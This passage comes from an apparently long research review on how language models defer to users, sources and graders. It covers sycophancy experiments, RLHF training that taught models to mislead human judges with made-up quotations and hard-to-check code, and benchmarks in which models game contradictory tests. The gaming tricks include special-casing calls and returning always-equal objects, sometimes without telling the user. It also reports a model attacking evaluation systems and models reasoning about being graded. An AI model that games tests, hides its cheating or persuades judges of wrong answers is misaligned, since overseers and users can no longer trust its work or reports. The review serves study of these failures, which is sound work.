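|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
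| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

All 18 models scored higher on instructions. A model that disputes a claim in conversation may therefore write it into a report without comment. The model may be deferring to the user's belief, or it may treat checking the claim as outside its task.

The models' ranking is more dependable than their individual scores. In conversation, every model scored between 8 and 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash, but the ranking hardly changed. A score near zero could mean either that the model judges claims on their merits or that it wouldn't change its answer even if the user offered good evidence. Botas and colleagues removed prompts that contained new evidence, so their test can't distinguish the two.

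### A user's belief is also evidence

A sensible person becomes a little less sure when someone disagrees, and much less sure if the other person is usually right. A model that moves towards a user's belief may be doing the same. An experimenter needs some idea of how much movement the belief justifies before calling it sycophantic.

Bayes' rule gives the answer when the reliability of the source is known. Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and a model is 80% sure of A. A source that is right with probability $r$, whichever option is true, then names B. If its mistakes are independent of the model's, the model's confidence in A should become

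$$P(A \mid \text{source names } B) = \frac{0.8\,(1-r)}{0.8\,(1-r) + 0.2\,r}.$$

For a source that is right 90% of the time, this is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.08}{0.26} \approx 31\%,$$

so the model should switch to B. For a source that is right 60% of the time, it is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.32}{0.44} \approx 73\%,$$

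so the model should keep A with slightly less confidence. In general, it should switch only if the source is more reliable than the model is confident.

The standard experiment can penalize a model for following this rule. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answers to 1,000 two-option questions and gets 80% of them right. If it always followed a source that is right 90% of the time, its accuracy would rise to 90%. But the experimenter discards the 200 questions the model gets wrong and has the source name the wrong answer to the other 800, so the same policy scores zero. The experimenter knows that the source is wrong on all of these questions, but the model has been told that it is usually right.

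With more than two options, the calculation also depends on which wrong answers sources tend to give. If nearly everyone who gets the question about Australia wrong says Sydney, then hearing "Sydney" is weak evidence, and the two-option figures apply. If wrong answers are spread evenly over many options, two people are unlikely to make the same mistake, so a source that names a particular option deserves more weight.

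Nobody knows how often the user in a typical prompt is right. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *BASIL* by comparing how models respond to a prediction from the user and to the same prediction from someone else. They asked models for probabilities in three versions of each problem: with no opinion, with a named third party's prediction of the outcome, and with the user's. The problems concerned how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether it was acceptable in a particular culture. The table gives shifts in log-odds, where 0.4 would move a model from 50% to about 60%.

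| Model | Third party's belief, compared with none | User's belief, compared with third party's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 |

About four-fifths of GPT-4o mini's total shift occurred when the belief belonged to a third party. An experimenter who left out that condition would have attributed the whole shift to the user. Llama 3.2 3B's answers shifted only when the belief was the user's.

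The comparison is useful but imperfect. A user who mentions that Emma expects a deal to close may well agree with her, so part of the third-party shift could be deference to the user. But a model might reasonably trust the person describing a situation more than a named third party, so part of the extra shift for the user could be legitimate.

Atwell and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to calculate the answer implied by each model's own stated probabilities, then measured how far the model's actual answer was from it. When GPT-4o mini had moved too far in response to other evidence, adding the user's belief increased its error by 0.097. When it had moved too little, adding the user's belief reduced its error by 0.104, so the average error across all cases barely changed. A model can therefore look more rational because one error offsets another. The calculation also does not count the user's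 opinion as evidence, so any weight a model gives that opinion is treated as a departure from the target, even if the user is reliable.

### How sure the model was

Two models can give a user's belief the same weight and still switch at very different rates. Yao and colleagues separated the two influences in 13 versions of open models from five families. The *gap* is the model's lead for its own answer over the suggested one, measured as a difference in log-probability. The *push* is how much of that lead a suggestion removes:

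$$\text{push} = \text{gap without the suggestion} - \text{gap with it}.$$

On a two-option question, Bayes' rule says that a stated belief from a source that is right with probability $r$ should push the model's log-odds toward that belief by $\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$, whatever the model's initial confidence. For a source that is right 90% of the time, this is about 2.2. That is enough to change the answer of a model that is 80% sure of the other option, but a model that is 99% sure would still be 92% sure afterwards.

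The training that turns a raw model into an assistant made the typical gap two to twenty times larger, depending on the model and the dataset. The assistants switched less often than the raw models, even though suggestions pushed them no less. Yao and colleagues therefore warn against treating a low switching rate as resistance to influence, since a larger gap keeps a model from accepting corrections just as well as it keeps it from accepting bad suggestions.

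A stated belief apparently sways a model partly by repeating one of the options. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, yet it had at least half the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B. An experiment that compares a stated belief only with no statement at all will count the effect of repetition as sycophancy, so it also needs a condition that mentions the option without endorsing it.

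### The same claim from different sources

If models mainly want to please the user, a false claim should lose most of its force when it comes from somebody else. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested this on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and on the Luna and Terra versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, using difficult multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. They kept the wrong answer the same and changed who endorsed it:

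- the user ("I believe the answer is B")
- a friend or another person without credentials
- a professor or other expert
- a textbook, encyclopedia or similar reference
- several independent sources in agreement
- a lookup tool that the model itself called

Models adopted the wrong answer from every kind of source. Credible sources persuaded them far more often than the user did, and a person without credentials did so somewhat less often than the user. Lookup tool results were particularly persuasive, but most models were nearly as likely to follow a user who said a tool had returned the answer. The answer therefore seemed little more credible when it came from the tool itself.

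In another set of prompts, the researchers stated that an independent source had been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Models followed the source more often when its stated accuracy was higher. Bayes' rule requires a shift in this direction, but the result doesn't show that the models shifted by the right amount.

A model that favors answers the user would approve of could also produce these results, because a user who writes "A professor says the answer is B" probably believes it. To rule this out, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad had the user and the source endorse different wrong answers in the same prompt, and swapped the answers between them to cancel any preference for one option. When models abandoned the correct answer, they sided with the more credible source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin, which is the opposite of what putting the user's approval first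 would produce.

The user's opinion still influenced the models' answers more than the opinion of a person without credentials did. That difference could come from some remaining approval-seeking, or models may give less weight to second-hand reports such as "a friend thought it was B."

### The user as source and as audience

The user who states a claim also reads the answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad separated these roles by keeping the user's false belief in the prompt and changing who would see the reply. In the *user-visible* condition, they told the model that the user would see its answer and might respond. In the *private-grader* condition, they told it that only an independent grader would see the answer and that the user could never retrieve it. In both conditions, they told the model that its score depended only on factual correctness.

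A model that ignored these instructions would behave identically in both conditions, so the researchers checked that the models could use the instructions. They asked the models who would receive the output and what determined the score. They also added a second decision to the factual question, in which a model could choose RELAY, which earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, or SAFE, which earned 0.4 points in either case. The best choice was therefore RELAY when the user could see the response and SAFE otherwise. In other versions SAFE always earned more, which would reveal whether a model simply chose RELAY whenever the user could see the response. The models could identify who would see their answers and use that information in their choices.

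Even so, the user's false belief shifted the models' factual answers by a similar amount in both conditions. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad conclude that the deference does not appear to depend on whether the user sees the answer.

This is good evidence against one version of the approval-seeking explanation, in which the model privately keeps its original answer and gives a different one to please a reader. It is weaker evidence against other versions, because the researchers had told the models in both conditions that the user's approval would not affect the score. A model that flatters users only when doing so raises its score would have had no reason to flatter them in either condition. The comparison therefore tests whether being seen by the user matters, but not what would happen if the user's rating counted.

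Training could also have produced a habit that no longer depends on the audience. If raters rewarded agreement with the user in thousands of conversations, a model may have learned to shift its answer towards whatever follows the words "I believe". It would do this for a private grader too. The experiment changes the information the model has about its current audience, but it can't undo this training.

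The private grader is also an evaluator, so a model that treats a user's suggestion as a hint about the answer key would follow it in both conditions and thereby track the grader's expected judgment. The RELAY task shows that models can use information about the audience when points explicitly depend on it, but not that they do so when choosing a factual answer. The models also answered the factual questions with a single letter, so they could not soften a correction or praise a mistaken idea, which is where an audience might matter most.

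### Resisting users and accepting good evidence

Training a model to ignore users is easy to confuse with training it to follow the truth. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad therefore measured how often models adopted an answer suggested by the user or by a source described as trustworthy. The suggested answer was false on half of the questions, where the model had started with the right answer, and true on the other half, where it had started with a wrong one.

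| Model | Adopts the user's answer | Adopts the credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it hardly distinguished a credible source from an ordinary user. Even if every switch to the credible source's answer had been a correction, it would have accepted only 54% of the corrections it was offered. Sonnet 5 switched too readily. It adopted the credible source's answer 98% of the time, so it must have abandoned at least 96% of its correct answers when that source contradicted them. It adopted the user's answer 78% of the time, so it must have abandoned at least 56% of its correct answers when a user contradicted them.

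How much of this is a fault depends on how sure the models were. Opus 5 may have been surer of its answers, which would lower both of its rates. To control for this, the researchers also changed the behaviour of individual models, for instance with system prompts that warned against deferring to the user. The prompts didn't mention other sources, but models that followed the user less often as a result also followed credible sources less often. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 in the four leading models and 0.90 in two smaller open ones.

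In Liu and colleagues' experiment, similar instructions raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 7.2 points when users stated false beliefs, but did not improve DeepSeek's or Doubao's, partly because some correct answers became "Uncertain". Counting only agreement with false beliefs would have made such a change look like an improvement.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad then looked for the connection inside the two open models. They used examples of sycophantic answers to identify 1,000 of each model's billions of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and set them to zero. On new questions with familiar wording, Llama 3.1 8B then gave in to the user 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%. Zeroing a random set of similar weights made no difference. The targeted change barely affected scores on most tests of general ability, but it also roughly halved the model's movement towards correct answers from reliable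 sources, from 6.14 to 2.86 in log-odds.

When the researchers chose weights using only examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same as before, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples. This suggests that deference to users and deference to reliable sources depend on some of the same weights, though part of the mechanism may be specific to users. The change also had no consistent effect on flattering feedback or on excessive validation of users' personal views. Overweighting evidence may therefore explain factual errors such as answering Sydney, but there is less reason to think it explains praise for a bad poem.

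### Whether models learned deference from ratings

The common explanation is that people prefer to hear that they are right, and that models trained on their ratings learn to tell them so. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how training on such ratings, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), could have this effect. The explanation requires both that raters reward unwarranted agreement and that training turns that reward into deference, and researchers can check each separately.

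Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether raters in three large collections of human preferences favored responses that validated the user. They scored how much each response did so, then took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating response and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less validating one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common outcome in all three.

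Much of this preference was harmless, because people also favoured agreement when the user was right. For valid factual claims, the preference for agreement was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But for invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether raters reward unwarranted agreement therefore depends a good deal on who they are and what researchers ask them to judge.

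Even reasonable ratings could teach a model to defer to users. If most users in the training data are right, agreeing with them and telling the truth earn the same reward, as in any set of concordant trials. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could learn a general link between agreement and reward from such data. They did not train a model on these collections, so they could not say how strong the link would be.

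Yao and colleagues tested the second part of the explanation on models at successive stages of training. Raw models, which had only learned to predict text, already shifted their answers towards claims in the prompt and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Across ten comparisons between kinds of suggestion, the raw models and the assistants built from them agreed in 196 of 200 cases on which kind had more effect. Ratings can't have created that pattern, because the raw models had never received any.

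The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which offers no reason and no alternative, the raw models mostly kept their correct answers. Every assistant gave up more correct answers than its raw version did at the same level of certainty. When the user's objection named a wrong alternative, assistants adopted it on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence accompanied the original question. One family, OLMo-2, switched on every question it had been surest about, although an ordinary user's opinion is not strong enough evidence to justify that.

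Later training does add deference that weighing evidence can't explain, at least in these models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. But ratings may not be its main source. In the Tülu 3 family, deference was strongest after the model learned to imitate example conversations, and the next stage, training on preferences between answers, reduced it. In OLMo-2, deference grew at each stage. Example conversations in which an assistant apologizes and corrects itself could teach a model to give way without anyone rating its answers.

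People do seem to rate a less deferential assistant lower. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (November 2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. One told it to put accuracy before agreement, two told it to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the baseline added nothing. All four versions scored between 53% and 54.3% on ordinary knowledge questions, but they differed greatly when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. In a separate study, 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of the versions and rated it out of 5:

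| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Observed mean ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | Respect 3.66, satisfaction 3.76, trust 3.73 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | Satisfaction 4.41, trust 4.26 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | No significant difference from baseline |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | Respect 4.47; no significant difference from baseline |

A developer who selected models by these ratings would reject the version that is most accurate under pressure, but would have no clear reason to prefer the strongly sycophantic version to the baseline. The ratings could therefore help keep a model deferential without making it extremely so.

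The participants discussed policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, so they were not knowingly choosing falsehoods over facts. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on different questions, with a simulated user. The instructions also changed both the assistant's manner and its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked its tone. To find out which mattered, an experimenter would have to vary warmth and agreement separately, and have people rate friendly corrections as well as curt endorsements.

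## Setting the truth against what a grader would accept

Most evaluators don't tell the model what they believe. The answer is graded by a rater or against an answer key after the model gives it, so a model that follows the evaluator's judgment has to predict it. This avoids a problem in sycophancy experiments, where the model could reasonably count a stated belief as evidence. But it also makes the results harder to interpret in another way, because when a model gives a wrong answer that the evaluator would accept, the experimenter still has to find out whether that is why the model gave it.

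### Popular misconceptions

If many people believe something false, a model that predicts their judgment should repeat it. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* on this principle, covering subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. They drafted questions that some people would answer falsely, tested them on the largest version of GPT-3, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. They kept 437 questions and wrote another 380 without testing them on the model.

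An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, while a person with internet access answered 94% truthfully. Of the model's answers, 21% were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. The questions were selected partly on the basis of GPT-3's failures, so the 58% does not estimate how truthful it was in general.

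Larger models usually did worse. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on control questions that had the same sentence structure but didn't involve a misconception, so sentence structure doesn't explain the decline.

Lin and colleagues attribute GPT-3's false answers on TruthfulQA to "imitative falsehoods", false statements that are likely in the text a model learned to predict. A larger model learns that text better, including its superstitions. GPT-3 had learned only to predict text, so it can't have picked up the superstitions from raters who approved of them. A model trained on ratings might give the same answers because it repeats common text, believes the claims, or expects a reader to accept them. TruthfulQA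 can't distinguish these causes, and stylistic cues also give away many of its answers.

Telling the model that a physicist will read the answer would not settle the matter either. A model that merely continues text might also drop the superstition, because writing addressed to physicists contains fewer superstitions. The person scored 94%, so a careful judge would also reject most of these misconceptions. The questions are therefore conflict trials only if the model predicts that its evaluator will be hurried or credulous.

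### Errors that judges miss

A more direct approach is to measure which wrong answers real judges accept, before and after training that rewards approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) did this with two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. The reference answers for the reading questions came from people with no time limit, and those for the programs came from a full set of tests.

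The training used automated substitutes for human approval. For reading, these were two reward models, which are programs trained to predict people's judgments. One was trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. For programming, the training rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgments mistaken, before → after |
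|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, chat preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. Wen and colleagues calculated the acceptance rates on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it missed doesn't explain the rise in acceptance. Laziness among the evaluators doesn't explain it either, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

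In these tasks, the model could influence the verdict as well as predict it. The model trained on the reading task made up statistics and quotations that people found convincing. The model trained on the programming task wrote tangled code that was hard to check by eye, and its faulty programs often passed every test the judges thought of.

It is much less clear whether the models knew the truth and gave it up. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading questions were unanswerable. The reward models never received the passage. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can improve only by becoming more persuasive.

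Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment that used chat preferences, but with a newer model that saw full passages and could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When they truncated the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the original pattern did not return, so truncation can't be the whole explanation. They did not repeat the part with human judges or retrain the programming model, whose instructions were also truncated in about 30% of problems. The original study is therefore good evidence that rewarding approval can make errors more convincing, but weak evidence that a model will abandon a correct answer it is able to give.

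Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar pattern with an AI judge. A small Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without a key, and learned to prefer those it had accepted. Zhou kept a hidden answer key for measuring accuracy. If $a$ is the share of answers that are right, $t$ the share of right answers the judge accepts and $f$ the share of wrong answers it accepts, the pass rate is

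$$p = at + (1-a)f.$$

Before training, 20.9% of answers were correct, and the judge accepted 96.4% of the correct answers and 65.1% of the wrong ones. The pass rate was therefore $0.209 \times 0.964 + 0.791 \times 0.651 \approx 0.72$, and more than two-thirds of the answers that passed were wrong. After training, the pass rate was 0.94 and accuracy was still about 0.20. When Zhou instead rewarded agreement with the answer key, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's acceptance of wrong answers did not increase.

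The pass rate can exceed the accuracy $a$ by at most $1-a$, so a model that is usually right can gain little by exploiting its judge. Zhou kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning. When models from the same family reasoned first, they got 76% to 88% right, and their pass rate exceeded their accuracy by only 9 to 13 points. So, as with the shortened passages, the model mostly learned to make its errors more acceptable to the judge on problems it could not solve without reasoning.

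Adding other judges gave little protection, since judges from three model families unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training. Requiring the judge to commit to its own solution before using the one it was judging reduced its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1%. An experimenter who needs reference answers should therefore avoid taking them from a panel of judges that have all seen the model's answer first.

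Giving people more time may not be enough either. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 people to check GPT-4's answers to questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. After researching the answers online, participants were more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

In programming tasks, the experimenter can build a mistake into the evaluator on purpose. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes tasks from two existing benchmarks and alters the tests to contradict the written specification. For instance, the specification might describe a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime, so a correct function fails. A model can pass only by violating the specification or interfering with the tests, so a model that follows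 the specification should score zero.

The instructions told models to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and not to shape their code to pass it. When the experimenters changed one expected value in the tests for tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 still passed 76% of the time. On self-contained puzzles with the same kind of change, it passed 2.9% of the time.

A test with a single wrong value can look like an odd but genuine requirement, so Zhong and colleagues also made a version that is harder to misread. They kept the original test and added another that required a different result for the same input, which no sensible specification would do. A model can pass both tests only with a trick, such as counting calls to the function and returning a different result the second time, or returning an object that compares as equal to anything. GPT-5 passed 54% of these tasks in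 the software projects.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave newer models 20 small tasks, each with four sound tests and one that contradicted the specification. The models had to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but the instructions also said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts:

| Model | Cheated | Clearly explained the conflict, among attempts that cheated |
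|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

In 97% of the attempts in which they cheated, the models recognized in their reasoning that the test and the specification disagreed. This doesn't show that they put a grader ahead of the user, because the instructions asked for two incompatible things. Kimi usually told the user what it had done and asked for the test to be corrected, as an honest programmer might after deciding that passing the test came first. Gemini's behavior is harder to explain this way because it didn't tell the user.

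Contradictory tests are more informative than the common alternative of looking for a drop in performance on hidden tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming projects, with visible tests of individual features and hidden tests that combined them. Leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and smaller models had larger drops. Some agents may have written code merely to satisfy the visible tests, but combining features is also harder than making each work alone, so an honest but weak programmer would show a drop too.

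### Why the model matched a faulty test

Suppose a model's function reports that 7 is not prime, as the faulty test requires. There are at least four possible reasons, and each makes a prediction that an experimenter can check:

| Reason | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The model can't write the correct function | It also fails a matched task with sound tests |
| It takes the tests to be the real instructions | It stops when told that the specification has priority, even if only passing code is accepted |
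| It memorized a published solution or key | It gives the memorized answer even after the experimenter changes the faulty test |
| It knows the right answer but gives the one that will pass | It follows each change to the test, and stops if reporting the fault is accepted instead |

The unaltered benchmark tasks serve as the matched tasks. Models cheated more often on altered tasks whose original versions were easier, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they cheated because they couldn't solve the problem. Memorization is also unlikely to explain the cheating, because Zhong and colleagues had just invented the faulty values.

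Clear instructions greatly reduced cheating on the puzzles. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of puzzles with contradictory tests when the prompt asked it to follow the specification and pass all the tests, but on only 1% with the strictest prompt, which told it to stop and explain any flaw. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The choice of prompt did not significantly affect performance on the original puzzles, so the stricter wording had not simply made the models worse at programming.

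Ozer and Nti also tried adding a short passage that gave the specification priority. None of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts, whereas the five that had cheated before did so in 88% of the comparable attempts. This result is consistent with the models having only misunderstood what the user wanted, but also with their having aimed only for acceptance, because the passage called reporting a conflict "an acceptable outcome" and so made it an easy way to be accepted. Separating these explanations would require a prompt that gives the specification priority but says that only code that passes every test will be accepted.

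The software projects give better evidence that misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the cheating. GPT-5's cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests was 54% under strict instructions and rose only to 66% under looser ones. Zhong and colleagues then gave models a way to report the fault and end the task immediately. GPT-5's rate fell to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Without this option, the models kept receiving messages that their code had failed. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating therefore depended on having no other way to finish.

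Giving agents a way to report the fault doesn't always prevent cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) prohibited special handling of test inputs and told agents to write "ABORT" if they could not complete the task properly. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents who weren't told this cheated in 4 of 68. The added sentence changes neither the correct program nor the rules, so the difference looks like an effect of what the evaluator will accept. The comparison is imperfect because Vaid told the agents in the second group that they belonged to a team.

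Vaid also tested the misunderstanding explanation by telling agents that the test was faulty. These agents could see a teammate's cheating solution, which the system had accepted.

| Model | Passed the faulty test | Passed it after being told it was faulty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% | 81% |

A model that had mistaken the test for a genuine requirement should have stopped cheating. About half of the cheating by GPT-4.1 and Terra stopped, but most of Luna's continued. The teammate's solution showed the agents how to cheat and suggested that cheating would succeed, so they would probably have cheated less without it. In a related condition, Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat but received no warning about the test, and it reported the fault all 84 times.

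### Answer keys with mistakes in them

Benchmarks also contain unintended conflict trials. Lin and colleagues gave an outside checker 100 TruthfulQA questions, each with one answer marked true and one marked false, and the checker disagreed with 7 of the markings. They suspect that some of these disagreements were the checker's mistakes.

If an answer key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, a model that gives only true answers scores 95%, so one that scores 97% must have matched at least 20 of the wrong entries. A model would rarely match that many by chance. One that errs on 10% of four-option questions, with its errors spread evenly over the three wrong options, should match only about 3% of the wrong entries, or one or two of the 50.

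A surplus of matches doesn't show that the model predicted the key's mistakes. It may have memorized the key, or learned the same falsehood from the source that misled the key's writer. The experimenter can test for memorization by changing a name or number so that the question has a new correct answer. To test for a shared false belief, the experimenter can ask about the same fact in ordinary conversation. If the model answers correctly there but gives the key's answer in the benchmark's format, a false belief is a poor explanation. Repeating this comparison on questions from the same benchmark whose keys are right shows how much the change of format alone affects the model's answers.

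An AI judge used in training works like an answer key that contains mistakes. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examines four judges and two student models. At the judges' default threshold for accepting an answer, the students learned to give wrong answers that the judge rewarded on 7 to 19 of every 100 training questions. A stricter threshold reduced this to about one, but the students then withheld answers they knew on 20 to 44 of every 100 new questions. Counting only false answers would therefore make the stricter threshold look like an improvement.

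The judges also rejected many answers that the students clearly knew. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, they rejected between 35% and 48% of the right answers that an untrained student gave in all 32 attempts. These questions make unusually good conflict trials because the experimenter has strong evidence of what the model would say without the judge's influence. If the model stops giving such an answer after training, it is unlikely to be because it doesn't know the answer.

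### Cheating in real evaluations

Evaluators also find models exploiting graders in tests that weren't designed to detect it. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe a review of past tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. They distinguish agents that find a leaked solution from agents that exploit a weakness in the scoring. Cheating accounted for successful solutions in at least 0.1% to 4.8% of the records, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating.

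These rates are far below those in *ImpossibleBench*, but the two can't be compared directly. In an ordinary benchmark an honest solution usually passes, so most trials are concordant and an agent has little to gain by cheating. These rates also count only successful cheating, and CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common.

According to NIST's *Background*, the agency classifies a solution as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's purpose, whether or not the model understood that purpose. This is the right standard for deciding whether a score is valid, but it is less useful for deciding what the model was tracking, because an agent that looks up a published solution may have interpreted looking things up as part of the task.

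Asking the agent afterwards doesn't resolve this. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. When asked about these attempts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. They often said the behaviour was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding.

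In one case, a configuration error made the task impossible, and the model repeatedly tried to break into the systems running the evaluation. The error accidentally created a contradictory test, but there was no matched task for comparison. Running the same model on the repaired task, with the same rules, would show whether it attacked those systems only because it had no legitimate way to succeed.

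## Changing what the model believes about its grader without changing the prompt

A test that contradicts the specification is informative only if the model can compare the two. But a model that notices the contradiction may realize that an experimenter put it there, and may then give the answer it thinks the experimenter wants. Telling a model what its grader wants carries the same risk. Experimenters can instead first change what the model believes about its grader, then give it an ordinary task that doesn't mention the grader's preference.

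### When the conflict gives the test away

People also react to what they think an experiment is for. Psychologists call the cues that let participants guess its purpose *demand characteristics*. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards became cruel to students playing prisoners. The researchers attributed this to the prison environment, but they had encouraged the guards to be tough, and one guard later said he had performed cruelty to give them something to study. To the extent that other guards did the same, the experiment measured their guesses about what the researchers wanted. As a precaution, researchers often put each participant in only one condition, so that nobody sees the comparison being tested.

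Language models learn a good deal about experiments on language models from research in their training text. Evaluation awareness can also grow during training. *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Reasoning about being evaluated appeared in 2.0% of transcripts early in the run and 20.6% late in it.

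Counting such remarks misses any awareness of the grader that a model doesn't write down. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 measurement in which Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. In Højmark and colleagues' own tests for reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%.

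A model that recognizes a test can look loyal to users or developers for the wrong reason. In one transcript, a model decided to follow the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice. In another, a model thought the grader's stated preference was a trap and followed the preference of OpenAI's leadership instead. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would have counted both as evidence against reward-seeking. Telling a model that only a private grader will see its answer, as in the sycophancy experiments, could prompt similar guesses about the test.

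Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, measured how much this matters. They asked models for short Python functions and added a note that the grader preferred one coding style while users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. Then they swapped the preferences and measured how far the style followed the grader's. When the note was in the user's message and users disagreed with the grader, the early o3 checkpoint shifted 56 points towards the grader's preference and the late one shifted 69. When leadership disagreed with the grader, the shifts were 50 and 48 points. When the note was in either of the two parts of the prompt that OpenAI ranks above the user's message, the early checkpoint shifted more than the late one.

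The comparison between checkpoints therefore depended on where the note was. GPT-5.5 was even less stable. With the note in the user's message, its answers shifted towards the grader by 19 points against one rival and 40 against the other. With a line of metadata hinting at a hidden task, they shifted away from the grader by 9 and 5 points.

The procedure worked when the researchers knew the right result in advance, since models they had instructed to please one party above all others reliably followed that party's preferences. Højmark and colleagues think that reasoning about the test most likely distorted the other results. They also found that the late checkpoint was worse at following instructions in general, which would make its shifts smaller. They argue against the in-prompt method partly because it did not show the increase in reward-seeking they expected. The instability is a better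 reason to distrust the method, because whether reward-seeking increased was what they needed to test.

### Seeing or following visible cues

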